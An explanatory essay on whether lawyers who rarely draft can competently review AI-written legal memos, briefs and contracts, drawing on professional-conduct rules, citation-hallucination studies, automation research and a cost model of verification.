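# Can Lawyers Who Never Drafted Review Legal Work Drafted by AI?

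## What lawyers must check and how they learned to check it

Much of a lawyer's work ends in a document, such as a memo that answers a client's or colleague's legal question, a brief that sets out an argument to a court, or a contract. One person writes a draft and another, often more senior, reviews it, checking that it is accurate, complete and fit for its purpose, and correcting it where it is not. Generative AI now produces many first drafts, but a lawyer who signs a brief is still responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever wrote it.

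Lawyers have mostly learned to review by drafting and having more experienced lawyers correct their drafts. As AI writes more first drafts, junior lawyers review more and draft less, and senior lawyers who once drafted may get out of practice. It matters to clients and courts whether lawyers can still review competently, because clients can seldom judge legal work for themselves and courts rely on lawyers to state the law accurately.

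### Drafting and mark-up

Suppose a client wants to end a supply contract two years early. Before AI, a partner (a senior lawyer who supervises others) would give the question to an associate (usually a junior lawyer). The associate would read the contract, search a legal database for statutes and cases, read the cases that looked relevant, check whether later courts had overruled them, work out which ones a court would have to follow, and write a memo. The partner would then mark up the memo, perhaps noting that a case was weaker than the associate made it sound, that the client would ask about damages, or that the associate needed to consider the notice clause. The associate would revise the memo and return it to the partner, and they might repeat this several times.

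A brief went through the same steps, with more people and a deadline. The partner often rewrote the argument, and before filing someone checked that each cited case existed and that each quotation matched its source. For a contract, the associate usually adapted a document from an earlier deal, and much of the skill lay in noticing which clauses the new deal needed that the old document lacked. The other side's lawyers then also marked up the draft.

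Clients paid for the documents, and drafting them also trained associates. An associate who had done the research had made dozens of small decisions about what to include and how strongly to put each point. When a more experienced lawyer marked up her draft, she could see which decisions that lawyer would have made differently, and she still remembered her own reasons. After some years she was marking up newer associates' drafts. The partner also gained a colleague who had read the cases and could answer questions about them. When AI writes the draft, the partner has no such colleague unless the associate reads the cases anyway.

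Not all firms ran this routine well. In the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, a lawyer named Levin says some firms encourage their juniors while others expect them to "figure it out themselves". Lawyers who opened their own practice soon after law school may never have had a partner mark up their drafts. AI-era training should therefore be compared with the uneven apprenticeship that firms actually offered.

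### The duties that assume competent review

In the United States, each state sets its own rules for lawyers, and most follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organization. Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to represent clients competently, with the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably requires. Under Model Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to see that the other complies. A supervisor who learns of a breach in time to limit the damage but fails to take reasonable action is also responsible for it. Neither rule covers how a lawyer learns to judge someone else's work.

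The ABA applied these rules to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI, identifies two requirements in the opinion. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and they must verify its output to a degree that depends on "the [generative AI] tool and the specific task". Verification is the part of review that checks individual statements against sources, such as whether a cited case exists and is described accurately. A lawyer may verify less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool.

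That standard is sensible but hard to apply. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and now has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. She can infer little about the arguments from her good experience with the summaries, and she may not notice that the task has changed. To check in proportion to the risk, she would need to know how often the tool fails at this task, how badly, and how easily a reader would notice. Williams finds that nobody has assembled such evidence for generative AI in law.

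The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules (22 NYCRR), effective June 1, 2026. Under its statewide policy, courts should neither forbid lawyers to prepare papers with AI nor make them disclose its use. A model rule, which each court may adopt or ignore, requires anyone who has used AI in preparing a paper to "carefully review" it and make sure, without relying on the tool, that none of the cases, statutes or other material in it is invented. Where a court adopts the rule, the lawyer's signature certifies that the review was done and that the paper contains no invented material. Elsewhere in the state the older rules still apply, under which a signature already certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument.

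Under the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance*, lawyers must not let agentic AI systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, prepare and file pleadings without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". The State Bar updated the guidance after the state's Supreme Court asked it in August 2025 to consider agentic AI.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, who advise clients and prepare most cases. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of August 17, applies its existing code of conduct to AI. Solicitors must provide a competent service (paragraph 3.2). Those who supervise others remain accountable for the work and must supervise it effectively (3.5). They must also ensure that the people they manage are competent and keep their knowledge and skills up to date (3.6). If a junior's false citations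 reach a court without adequate review, the supervisor may be in breach too. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal.

Under SRA rules, a firm must have its regulated work supervised by at least one person who has practiced as a lawyer for three years or more. In most firms, three years in practice used to include a good deal of drafting, but the rule does not require drafting experience. The supervisor's role has also grown. In June 2026, the SRA expanded its supervision guidance from nine pages to 24 after a Court of Appeal decision on who may conduct litigation, Legal Futures reported in *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The SRA now accepts that staff without a practicing lawyer's authorization may carry out litigation tasks, provided an authorized person keeps responsibility and exercises direction,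 supervision and control.

Court rules in England and Wales may also change. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report and consultation, considers whether lawyers need specific rules for preparing court documents with AI. According to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, the main proposal would require lawyers to declare AI use essentially only where AI has generated evidence that the court is to rely on. Legal argument is not evidence, so lawyers' existing duties would presumably remain the main safeguard for AI-drafted argument.

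Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic thus rely on a final check by a competent human reader, but at least one professional body has doubted whether that is enough. Williams reports that the New York State Bar Association's committee on AI, in ethics guidelines of 2026, reviewed the empirical studies and questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work. The committee still told lawyers to vet AI tools for reliability, accuracy and security, while conceding that independent studies and benchmarks for doing so were not available. In Williams's account, supervisors seem mainly not to understand the tool. A supervisor who has never done the legal task herself may not understand that either, and the committee's doubt would then apply at least as strongly.

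### Errors in the draft and errors of absence

How much understanding a reviewer needs depends on the kind of error in the draft. An error of commission is a mistake in what the draft says. The best-known example is a hallucination, which is false content that an AI system presents as fact, such as a case that does not exist. Courts have sanctioned many lawyers for filing documents that contain hallucinations. Misquoting a source or misstating a holding (what a court decided) is also an error of commission. An error of omission is the absence of something the draft needs, such as a controlling case, a material fact, or a contract clause.

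A reviewer can check for errors of commission by comparing the draft line by line with its sources. Some of these errors take little legal skill to find. A paralegal with database access can establish that a case does not exist, but deciding whether a real case supports the proposition in the draft requires reading and understanding it. Software also has more trouble with the second task. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, whose 2026 benchmark Williams describes, planted errors in legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The systems reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresentations of sources. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a lawyer using it would spend much of her time clearing false alarms.

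Omissions are harder to catch because the draft gives the reviewer nothing to look up. A lawyer who has handled thirty supply contracts may notice at once that the thirty-first has no clause on late delivery, and a litigator who knows the leading cases in her field will notice when one is missing. Checklists help as well. Williams therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the only way to find an omission is to redo the tool's work, and that reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle". But all these methods rely on knowledge from outside the draft, and the dispute over AI drafting is largely about where the reviewer is to get it. Williams cites a New York judge who regards "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings. For instance, a filing may ignore appellate decisions that bind the court even if every citation in it is genuine.

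The AI-specific rules deal more with false material in a filing than with missing authorities. New York's model certificate covers fabricated and fictitious material, so a brief that overlooks the controlling case can satisfy it. The general duty of competence still covers that omission. The SRA's code requires solicitors to draw a court's attention to relevant cases and statutes "of which you are aware", but this is little help when neither the AI tool nor the solicitor has found the case.

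### How good the drafts are, and who uses them

The very high error rates in older studies of legal AI do not show how often current tools make mistakes. Bar reports still quote studies in which general-purpose models answered most questions about case law incorrectly, but those studies tested models from 2024 and before.

The best recent comparison, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. Sixteen contract law professors from fourteen American law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask in office hours. The researchers chose forty, and the professors and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, wrote short answers. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors picked the answer they would rather give to a student, and they chose the AI answer about three-quarters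 of the time. All sixteen preferred AI on balance. The AI's lead was nearly as large on hypotheticals, which require applying the law to new facts, as on questions of recall. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers.

These results date from August 2025, and models have improved since. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used another AI model as the judge. They first checked that its choices matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor's did. Every model they ranked beat the human instructors, and the newest generation did best. AI judges are known to favor longer answers, among other biases, so the exact order matters less than the overall pattern.

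The comparison favored AI more than legal practice would. Wally Boston points out in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* that the professors had to answer briefly, on questions they had not written, and generally without doing any research. A partner's finished brief is much harder to beat than a professor's quick reply. Nobody in the study drafted a contract or searched for controlling authority across several jurisdictions, and the judges chose the answer they preferred without marking it against a key. The study is good evidence that AI writes short legal analysis to a standard that experts respect, but it does not show how often AI omits something that matters from a forty-page brief. Williams makes a similar complaint about existing legal benchmarks, which test whether a model can reason about a statute or identify a type of clause, but not how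 often it fails on the briefs and memos that lawyers actually produce.

Better drafts leave the reviewer fewer errors to find. But if the tool seldom invents cases, she gets less practice at spotting invented ones, and the errors that remain are probably the less obvious ones.

Estimates of AI use in the legal profession vary with what the surveys count. Williams cites one survey that found the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in the year to 2025, and a later one that found organization-wide use of roughly 40% in 2026. In the earlier period, nearly half of the law firm respondents said their firms had no AI policy, and most had received no training in using the tools. People in large firms describe use that is closer to universal. *Managing Partners Underscore That Training and Oversight Are Critical* (Alexander, 2026) reports on a New York State Bar Association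 panel in April 2026, where three managing partners agreed that AI had become as ordinary in a firm as the typewriter once was, but worried about lawyers relying on it too much.

Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The figure comes up in a discussion of people who represent themselves, so it should not be read as the share of lawyers' drafting that AI now does. None of these numbers separates first drafts, the use that matters most for training, from lighter uses such as summarizing or polishing.

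### Three claims and two groups of lawyers

The argument that AI drafting will damage legal review depends on three claims: good review needs legal skill, lawyers build this skill mainly by drafting, and reviewing alone neither builds nor preserves it. People who worry about junior lawyers tend to assert all three together, but any one could be false while the others are true, and the remedy would depend on which one was false.

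If good review needed little legal skill, firms could hand it to software and careful clerks with a checklist. This is most plausible for verifying citations and least plausible for finding omissions. If lawyers can build the skill without much drafting, such as by reading cases closely, arguing motions or working through exercises with an instructor, law schools and firms can replace the lost training, at some cost. And if reviewing AI drafts itself teaches people to review, junior lawyers may largely learn the skill on the job, since they will be doing a great deal of it.

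The claim about reviewing alone concerns two groups of lawyers. Some drafted for years and then stopped. They risk deskilling, which means losing a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Whether regular review can maintain their skill matters much more now than whether drafting originally built it. Other lawyers will never have drafted much. They risk never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it to them. Review might be enough to maintain a skill and still be a poor way to gain one.

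Evidence about one group is therefore a poor guide to the other. A fifty-year-old partner who reviews AI drafts well shows what someone can do after twenty years of writing and correction, but not how well an associate hired in 2026 will review in 2040. Most working lawyers fall between the two groups, having drafted for a few years before the tools arrived. The first lawyers to have capable AI throughout their training are only now entering practice.

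## The argument that reviewing requires having drafted

### Cline's bootstrapping problem

A lawyer needs expertise to review a draft critically, and she would normally have gained it by drafting. Cline, an AI governance attorney who has served as general counsel at four technology companies, calls this a "bootstrapping problem" in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* (2026) and sets out the argument in four steps.

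Lawyers become experts, in her account, through years of demanding work that more experienced lawyers supervise and correct. Writing also exercises abilities that reading does not. Writers have to recall and organize what they know, notice the gaps in it, and commit to a position while still unsure, whereas reviewers start from material that is already organized. When AI writes the first draft, junior lawyers begin as reviewers, without the experience of drafting and being corrected that reviewing requires. A senior lawyer notices that a memo lacks a controlling case, or slightly misdescribes a holding, because she once made such mistakes and someone corrected her.

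If every step of the argument holds, lawyers who start out as reviewers will review badly and improve slowly. Cline even says that, for learning, a competent AI draft is "worse than no draft at all". Juniors who have learned little may also go unnoticed, because AI may make their work adequate. Cline cites a trial in which AI improved the weakest law students' work the most.

Cline compares an associate who has written forty motions to dismiss (requests that a court throw out a claim at the start) with one who has read forty excellent ones. She says only the writer acquires a feel for patterns and strategy. That is plausible, though she cites no study comparing the two. The comparison also doesn't quite fit AI drafting, because future associates will be checking motions of mixed quality rather than reading excellent ones. What they learn probably depends on whether anyone tells them what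 they missed.

Cline expects two further losses. An experienced litigator has what Cline calls a "doctrinal geography", a mental map of how the cases in her field relate and where courts disagree. She built it by following citations and reading neighboring cases, which a junior may not do if a tool gives him three relevant cases and a summary. Lawyers also learn to judge the strength of their arguments by losing motions they expected to win. AI drafts sound confident whether or not the reasoning is good, so juniors may base their own confidence on the draft's tone. Giving up drafting does not by itself cause either loss. A lawyer can research a question without writing the memo, and she can learn from a lost motion that she only reviewed, provided she predicted the result beforehand.

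Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins reach a similar conclusion in *The training crisis* (April 2026), published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. They argue that a good result from AI takes a capable model, the right context, skill in using AI, and expertise in the field. These four factors multiply, so a brilliant model does little for someone who cannot judge its output. Skill with AI and expertise in the field are both forms of metis, a Greek word for practical wisdom that people gain only by doing. They call skill with AI fast metis, which takes weeks or months to gain, and legal judgment slow metis, which takes years. An associate may therefore learn to get polished drafts out of a model long before she can tell whether they are right. The difference in speed rests on Roberts and Wilkins's own observation, and in *AI & the Legal Profession*, a slide deck from the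 same project, they describe their ideas as lenses under test rather than finished pronouncements.

Proponents also argue that as AI improves, reviewers will need more judgment just as fewer of them acquire it. Most reviewers can catch an invented citation, but it takes judgment to spot a plausible contract clause that is slightly wrong for the deal. As models improve, subtle errors like this will make up a larger share of those that remain. However, errors should also become rarer, and clients could still be better off if error rates fall faster than reviewers' skill does.

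Roberts and Wilkins take seriously the objection that firms could build expertise in other ways. Simulations could take a junior through hundreds of negotiations and contract variations in a fraction of the usual time. Firms could pair seniors with juniors more deliberately, and AI could set exercises and compare drafts with expert benchmarks. They reply that people learn differently when a client's money or freedom is at stake, and note that pilots train in simulators for years and still fly as co-pilots before they fly alone. This is a good reason to keep juniors on live matters but a weaker one to have them write the drafts, since an associate who reviews an AI draft for a real client faces the same deadline and consequences as one who wrote it.

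### Bainbridge's plant operators

Engineers met this problem decades earlier in industrial plants. Once computers handle routine control, operators still have to monitor whether the automatic system is working properly and take over when it is not. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation removes the practice operators need for both jobs.

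Some of the loss is physical. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. A veteran who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. The mental loss matters more for lawyers. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a plant develops only through using it and seeing the results. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises probably don't understand much of it and remember even less. The people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would lack. Law firms now rely in much the same way on partners who drafted for twenty years.

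Bainbridge also argued that even someone whose only job is to watch the system and call a supervisor when something looks wrong has to know what correct behavior looks like, which takes training or special displays. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it. That problem grows as AI drafts come to match or surpass what a junior lawyer could write.

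She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators if that was impossible. Since no simulator can include a fault that nobody has foreseen, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely intervene. A law firm could adopt her first suggestion by having associates write some memos without AI.

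When a plant goes wrong, the operator may have only minutes or seconds to respond. A lawyer has an important advantage because she can examine the output before she relies on it, as Williams points out in contrasting her with an airline pilot. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. A reviewer can stop and read up on an area of law she is unsure about, but she has to know enough to realize that she should.

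### Whether legal drafting is deliberate practice

Cline takes her account of how lawyers become experts from psychology. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) attributed outstanding skill mostly to deliberate practice. The learner concentrates on improving, works on a task suited to what she already knows, gets immediate and informative feedback, and repeats the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses her errors and chooses the next exercise. Their model was the music student who practices the teacher's assignments alone between lessons.

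Drafting for a partner has some of these features. The associate repeats similar tasks, and a good mark-up is informative. But the comments may arrive days later, and she next drafts whatever clients need, whether or not it addresses her weaknesses. Ericsson and colleagues distinguish deliberate practice from paid work, which they call "far from optimal" for learning because deadlines and the consequences of mistakes push people toward methods they already trust. A baseball batter may face several hundred pitches in a three-hour practice session, but only five to fifteen in a game of the same length, of which one or two test a particular weakness. Years on the job also do not bring people to their limit by themselves. In one early study they describe, typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over twenty weeks once they could earn a bonus for it.

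Later research gives little more support to the idea that ordinary professional work builds expertise efficiently. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled the available studies in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014). Differences in accumulated practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, objected that the pooled studies counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. Using only the studies that met stricter criteria, they put the overall share at 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. But they also classed doing one's job as "naïve practice". On either view, an associate who drafts whatever comes in is not following the training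 program that Cline's theory describes.

Comparisons among people who have all practiced a profession are weak evidence about someone who has never done one of its central tasks, so even naïve drafting practice may be much better than none. But the comparisons lower the standard that a replacement for drafting has to meet. A firm that wants to train reviewers without much drafting only has to match what the old routine actually achieved, and a well-designed program of exercises with prompt feedback might do better.

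### A memo with three errors

Suppose a client wants to end a supply contract because the supplier keeps delivering late, and an AI tool writes a one-page memo advising that the client can do so immediately. The memo cites an invented case for the rule that three late deliveries in a year are enough to end a contract. It cites a real case to show that the client need not give notice, but the court in that case excused notice only because the supplier had already abandoned the contract. It also omits a ruling by the state's highest court that a customer who accepts late deliveries without complaint loses the right to end the contract over them.

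The reviewer catches the invented case by looking it up. She needs access to a legal database and enough familiarity with citations to tell a nonexistent case from one with a mistyped page number. A paralegal can learn this without ever drafting a memo. But once the citation is removed, someone still has to research whether any other authority supports ending the contract over late deliveries.

To catch the misstated holding, she has to open the case itself, separate what the court decided from what it said along the way, and notice which facts the result depended on. Law students start learning this in their first year, by reading cases and answering questions about them in class, well before they draft anything for a client. Drafting probably makes a lawyer more suspicious. One who has stretched a case to fit her argument, and had a partner point it out, knows how tempting that is and may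 distrust a sentence that suits the client so well. A reviewer who never drafted could also learn this suspicion by picking apart opponents' briefs. Without it, she may never open the case, especially when the memo reads smoothly.

The missing decision is an error of omission, and the hardest of the three errors to catch. Williams explains the difficulty by comparing generated text with the document searches that lawyers run in litigation. In a search, the collection is finite, so lawyers can check a sample and estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. There is no comparable collection of everything that belongs in a memo, so the reviewer has to work out for herself what should be there.

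To do that, she often needs to repeat only part of the work. If she knows the field, she may remember the decision. A practice guide on ending contracts may have a heading on waiver, which means giving up a right, in this case through one's conduct. A citator, a database tool that lists later decisions citing a case, might lead her from the real case in the memo to the missing one. She could also run her own search before reading the memo. All of these take less time than writing the memo again, but most work better if she already suspects that waiver is an issue. If waiver never occurs to her, she may not ask whether the client complained about the late deliveries.

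Lawyers learn about waiver from sources such as courses, treatises, litigation, and research for clients. Cline herself says the mental map of a field comes more from research than from writing. A firm could therefore let AI write its memos while associates still did the research, and the associates would keep much of the knowledge needed to find the missing decision.

Some lawyers doubt that anyone can review legal work well without having drafted it. In *Legal artificial intelligence is creating a hidden writing problem*, an ABA Journal column, Grey argues that lawyers discover their conclusions by putting them into words, and that editors can't find what they did not know to look for, however much they edit. (Grey works for iManage, which sells document management software to law firms.) In the supply contract example, an associate who drafted the memo herself would have to explain why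 the client could end the contract now, after months of accepting late deliveries, and she might see the problem while writing that explanation. Grey also cites a study by Nancy Sommers, in which student writers made surface changes when they revised, while experienced writers rethought their decisions and goals. This suggests that inexperienced reviewers will also make only surface changes to AI drafts. But writers revising their own work already know what they were trying to do, and the finding is also consistent with revision being a skill that teachers could teach directly.

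After the reviewer finds the missing decision, she still has to correct the memo's advice. The client may need to object in writing to the next late delivery and wait, or look for another ground. In Bainbridge's terms, the monitor has to take over. The reviewer can ask the AI tool for a new version, but she has to tell it what to advise and then review that version too.

### People who judge work they do not produce

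Many people review kinds of work they seldom produce. Editors improve novels they could not have written, and judges rule on contracts in industries where they never practiced. Partners sign off on sections of a document that specialists in other fields wrote. If these people do their jobs well, then someone can review a document well without having drafted one of the same kind.

The usual reply is that these judges and partners have drafted other documents. Most judges were lawyers first, and a partner who has never written a tax opinion has written many other opinions. This weakens the objection, but it also narrows Cline's claim, because it implies that skill carries over from one kind of document to another. A modest amount of drafting early in a career might then be enough, and firms would not need to preserve all the drafting that junior lawyers do.

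Judges also have help that the reader of an AI memo lacks. Each side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to point out what the other's brief omits, so the judge seldom has to spot a missing case alone. A firm could imitate this by assigning a second lawyer to attack the memo. It could also use AI for this. Grey advises lawyers to ask the tool to "fight" them and look for holes in their argument. In the supply contract example, a lawyer or a tool assigned to argue for the supplier would be likely to raise waiver.

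The better evidence for the objection comes from the work that Cline relies on. Ericsson and colleagues list judging livestock and diagnosing X-rays among the fields in which the best performers have more than ten years' experience. Radiologists don't learn to diagnose X-rays by producing them. People can evidently become expert judges through years of judging, but Ericsson and colleagues consider efficient learning impossible without adequate feedback. A radiologist may learn from a later operation that she missed a tumor. A lawyer who misses a case in a brief may hear about it from her opponent, but if she misses a clause in a contract that never leads to a dispute, she may never find out. An associate who only reviews therefore needs someone to check her reviews.

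A related objection is that recognizing a fault is easier than producing a sound text. A reader who could not write a better argument can still see that a conclusion does not follow. This is largely right for errors in what the draft says, and it is one reason that people with little drafting experience could still be useful reviewers. To notice an omission, however, the reviewer has to recall something that is not on the page. Bainbridge found a similar limit in industrial training. Simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach operators to recognize some faults, but recognition training did not prepare them for unknown faults or for choosing what to do next.

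Nearly all of today's good reviewers once drafted, but so did nearly all of the bad ones, so the good reviewers' background can't settle whether reviewing requires having drafted. In Thomson Reuters' *Designing lawyers*, a law firm author asks whether the profession was "conflating causation with correlation" in its assumptions about how lawyers gained expertise. Roberts and Wilkins similarly concede that nobody has ever shown that exhausted associates in the old apprenticeship, reading documents in a warehouse at three in the morning, were learning efficiently to spot privileged material (confidential communications that a party may withhold). But their example is document review, and associates are more likely to have learned something from drafting and getting a careful mark-up.

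### Learning from drafts that someone else wrote

Cline argues that novices learn from struggling alone and that the effort of "unguided exploration" helps build a lawyer's knowledge, but an article she cites in her footnotes on reducing mental effort weakens her claim. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) argues against leaving novices to find things out for themselves. One of the best-known findings behind that position is the worked-example effect, in which beginners often learn more from studying a problem with its solution written out than from trying to solve similar problems unaided, apparently because searching for a solution uses up the attention they need to understand it. The advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as learners gain experience.

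This suggests that a new associate could learn a good deal from reading sound memos before she writes any. It is less clear that she could do so from AI drafts. A worked example is normally correct and shows the steps, whereas an AI memo may contain errors she cannot detect and usually gives conclusions without the failed searches or the cases the tool passed over. A partner could turn an AI memo into a worked example by correcting it and explaining the reasoning. The effect also doesn't justify keeping associates reading for years, since at some point they would learn more by solving problems themselves.

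Cline also relies on a ranking of learning activities that the psychologist Michelene Chi proposed in 2009 and that Chi and Wylie (2014) present more fully in *The ICAP Framework*. They sort learners' visible behavior into four modes and predict that people learn more in each mode than in the one before. Writing a memo from scratch belongs in the constructive mode, because the writer produces ideas that go beyond her materials, and Cline ranks review lower. But Chi and Wylie classify the learner's behavior, not the task. Someone reading a text may be in any of the four modes, and the same should be true of someone reviewing one.

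| Mode, from least to most learning | What the learner does | What this could look like in reviewing an AI memo |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in the material without doing anything else | Reading the memo through and approving it |
| Active | Handles the material without adding ideas | Underlining key sentences and ticking off citations |
| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond the material | Listing the issues the memo should cover, then explaining in writing where it falls short |
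| Interactive | Develops ideas in dialogue with someone else | Defending those criticisms to a partner who argues back |

A similar table, MIT's *ICAP Table* (2023), classes critiquing other views while constructing one's own as interactive. An associate who works out her own answer and argues it against the memo with a colleague would be learning in the highest mode, above one who drafts alone. Drafting does not always rank high. Chi and Wylie class a student who copies a diagram as merely active, and the same presumably goes for an associate who copies a clause from an old contract.

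This is an extrapolation. Chi and Wylie's main evidence concerns students taking notes, drawing concept maps and explaining material to themselves, not associates' ability to find a missing case ten years later. There is also the practical objection that a reviewer can choose how much to do with a finished draft, whereas a writer starting from a blank page has to construct something. Bainbridge wondered whether operators would learn much about a plant from displays so clear that they did not have to think, and reviewers may likewise learn little from a clear, well-organized memo. They would probably slip into the passive mode unless a supervisor asked to see the list of issues or the written criticisms.

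Martin, one of the most optimistic writers, calls the training crisis a "category error" in *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers*, a column published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. He argues that people who fear the crisis confuse the tasks juniors do today with the purpose of having juniors, which includes giving them progressively harder decisions to make under supervision. He expects firms to offer a more deliberate apprenticeship in verification and judgment, but also expects a messy transition in which some firms ask juniors to check AI output without teaching them how.

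In such an apprenticeship, the associate reviewing the memo about late deliveries might list the possible obstacles to ending the contract before she opens the draft. She would then search for authority on each, compare her results with the memo, and explain the differences to a partner. She would have a fair chance of finding the waiver decision, and would learn something if the partner had to point it out. But she would also have done most of the research and much of the thinking that a first draft used to require, so the AI tool would have saved her little more than the time it takes to write a page.

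## The cost of checking and the incentive to train

The same trade-off may affect all legal work done with AI, even when no one is trying to learn from it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argued that the more efficient AI makes lawyers, the more they need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. If so, firms gain little from AI drafting and have little reason to stop teaching people to draft. Otherwise, firms can save money by using AI, and save more by spending less on their juniors.

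### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, starts from two weaknesses of AI tools. A model generates text without determining whether it is true, and its user usually cannot see how it reached an answer. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of everything they produce, so they must check all of it. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. On this view, the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important checking becomes.

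Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes Yuvaraj's definitions, which amount to a subtraction:

N = G − V

The net value of using AI for a task (N) is the efficiency gain (G) minus the verification cost (V). G is the savings in time, salaries and other resources, and V is the cost of manually checking the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance. AI is worth using when G is greater than V. Yuvaraj hypothesizes that V tends to rise with G.

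The subtraction leaves out the errors that survive the check. Let n be the average number of serious errors in an AI draft, d the share of them that the reviewer catches, and L the average loss from one she misses. AI is then worth using only if

G > V + n(1 − d)L

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the reviewer. AI drafts a memo that would have cost a firm $2,000 to write, and one of two people checks it.

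| | Skilled reviewer | Unskilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting cost saved (G) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of checking (V) | $900 (3 hours at $300) | $600 (4 hours at $150) |
| Serious errors per draft (n) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 90% | 50% |
| Average loss from a missed error (L) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from missed errors, n(1 − d)L | $500 | $2,500 |
| Net value | $600 gain | $1,100 loss |

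A firm that looked only at its time records would prefer the unskilled reviewer, because G − V is $1,400 for her and $1,100 for her skilled colleague. Including the expected loss from missed errors reverses the ranking, but timesheets don't record that loss, and much of it falls on the client.

Better AI narrows the gap between the skilled and unskilled reviewer. If serious errors fell to one in ten memos, the skilled reviewer would yield $1,000 and the unskilled one $900. The unskilled reviewer would be the better choice if errors fell below about one in thirteen. But if the remaining errors were also subtler, so that the skilled reviewer caught only 70% of them and the unskilled one only 10%, the two would yield $800 and $500 at an error rate of one in ten.

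A real lawyer does not know n or d. Williams concludes that a lawyer who cannot test a tool on the kind of task she does must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. Test results can also go out of date, because a model's performance can change while its name and version stay the same.

V need not rise as fast as G, however. Looking up thirty citations takes about as long whether the brief would have taken ten hours to write or forty. The best evidence for Yuvaraj is that AI drafts may contain more to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. The newer models put more citations in each document and drew them from less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25% with early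 models to 1.2% with the best 2024 model, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These were the default models for free ChatGPT users, so the figures are weaker evidence about the research tools that law firms pay for.

### The published critique

In November 2025 a practitioner criticized the paradox in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a column in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw. The columnist argued that AI has not created the duty to check, because lawyers already verify junior memos, expert reports and even partners' drafts. In the columnist's view, a draft of perhaps 60% quality still saves meaningful time, because the lawyer can start refining it and planning strategy right away. The columnist added that people make mistakes too, and that some litigators have long relied on cases they never read. The column also faulted Yuvaraj for having no timing data, relying on dated studies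 and general-purpose chatbots, and ignoring newer safeguards such as citation validation.

The first and third of these points change the calculation. V should include only checking beyond what a human draft would have needed, and the loss term should include only the additional errors. If a partner would have spent $600 checking an associate's memo and missed errors with an expected cost of $300, the skilled reviewer's gain from AI rises from $600 to $1,500.

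A British lawyer with more than three decades in practice commented under the column that AI errors can take longer to check. Someone looking for a real case stops when they find it, but someone looking for an invented one may search for a long time before giving up. The lawyer added that checking is as much about what AI omits as about what it includes. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI draft is as quick to check as a memo from a junior associate, who can also tell the partner where she looked.

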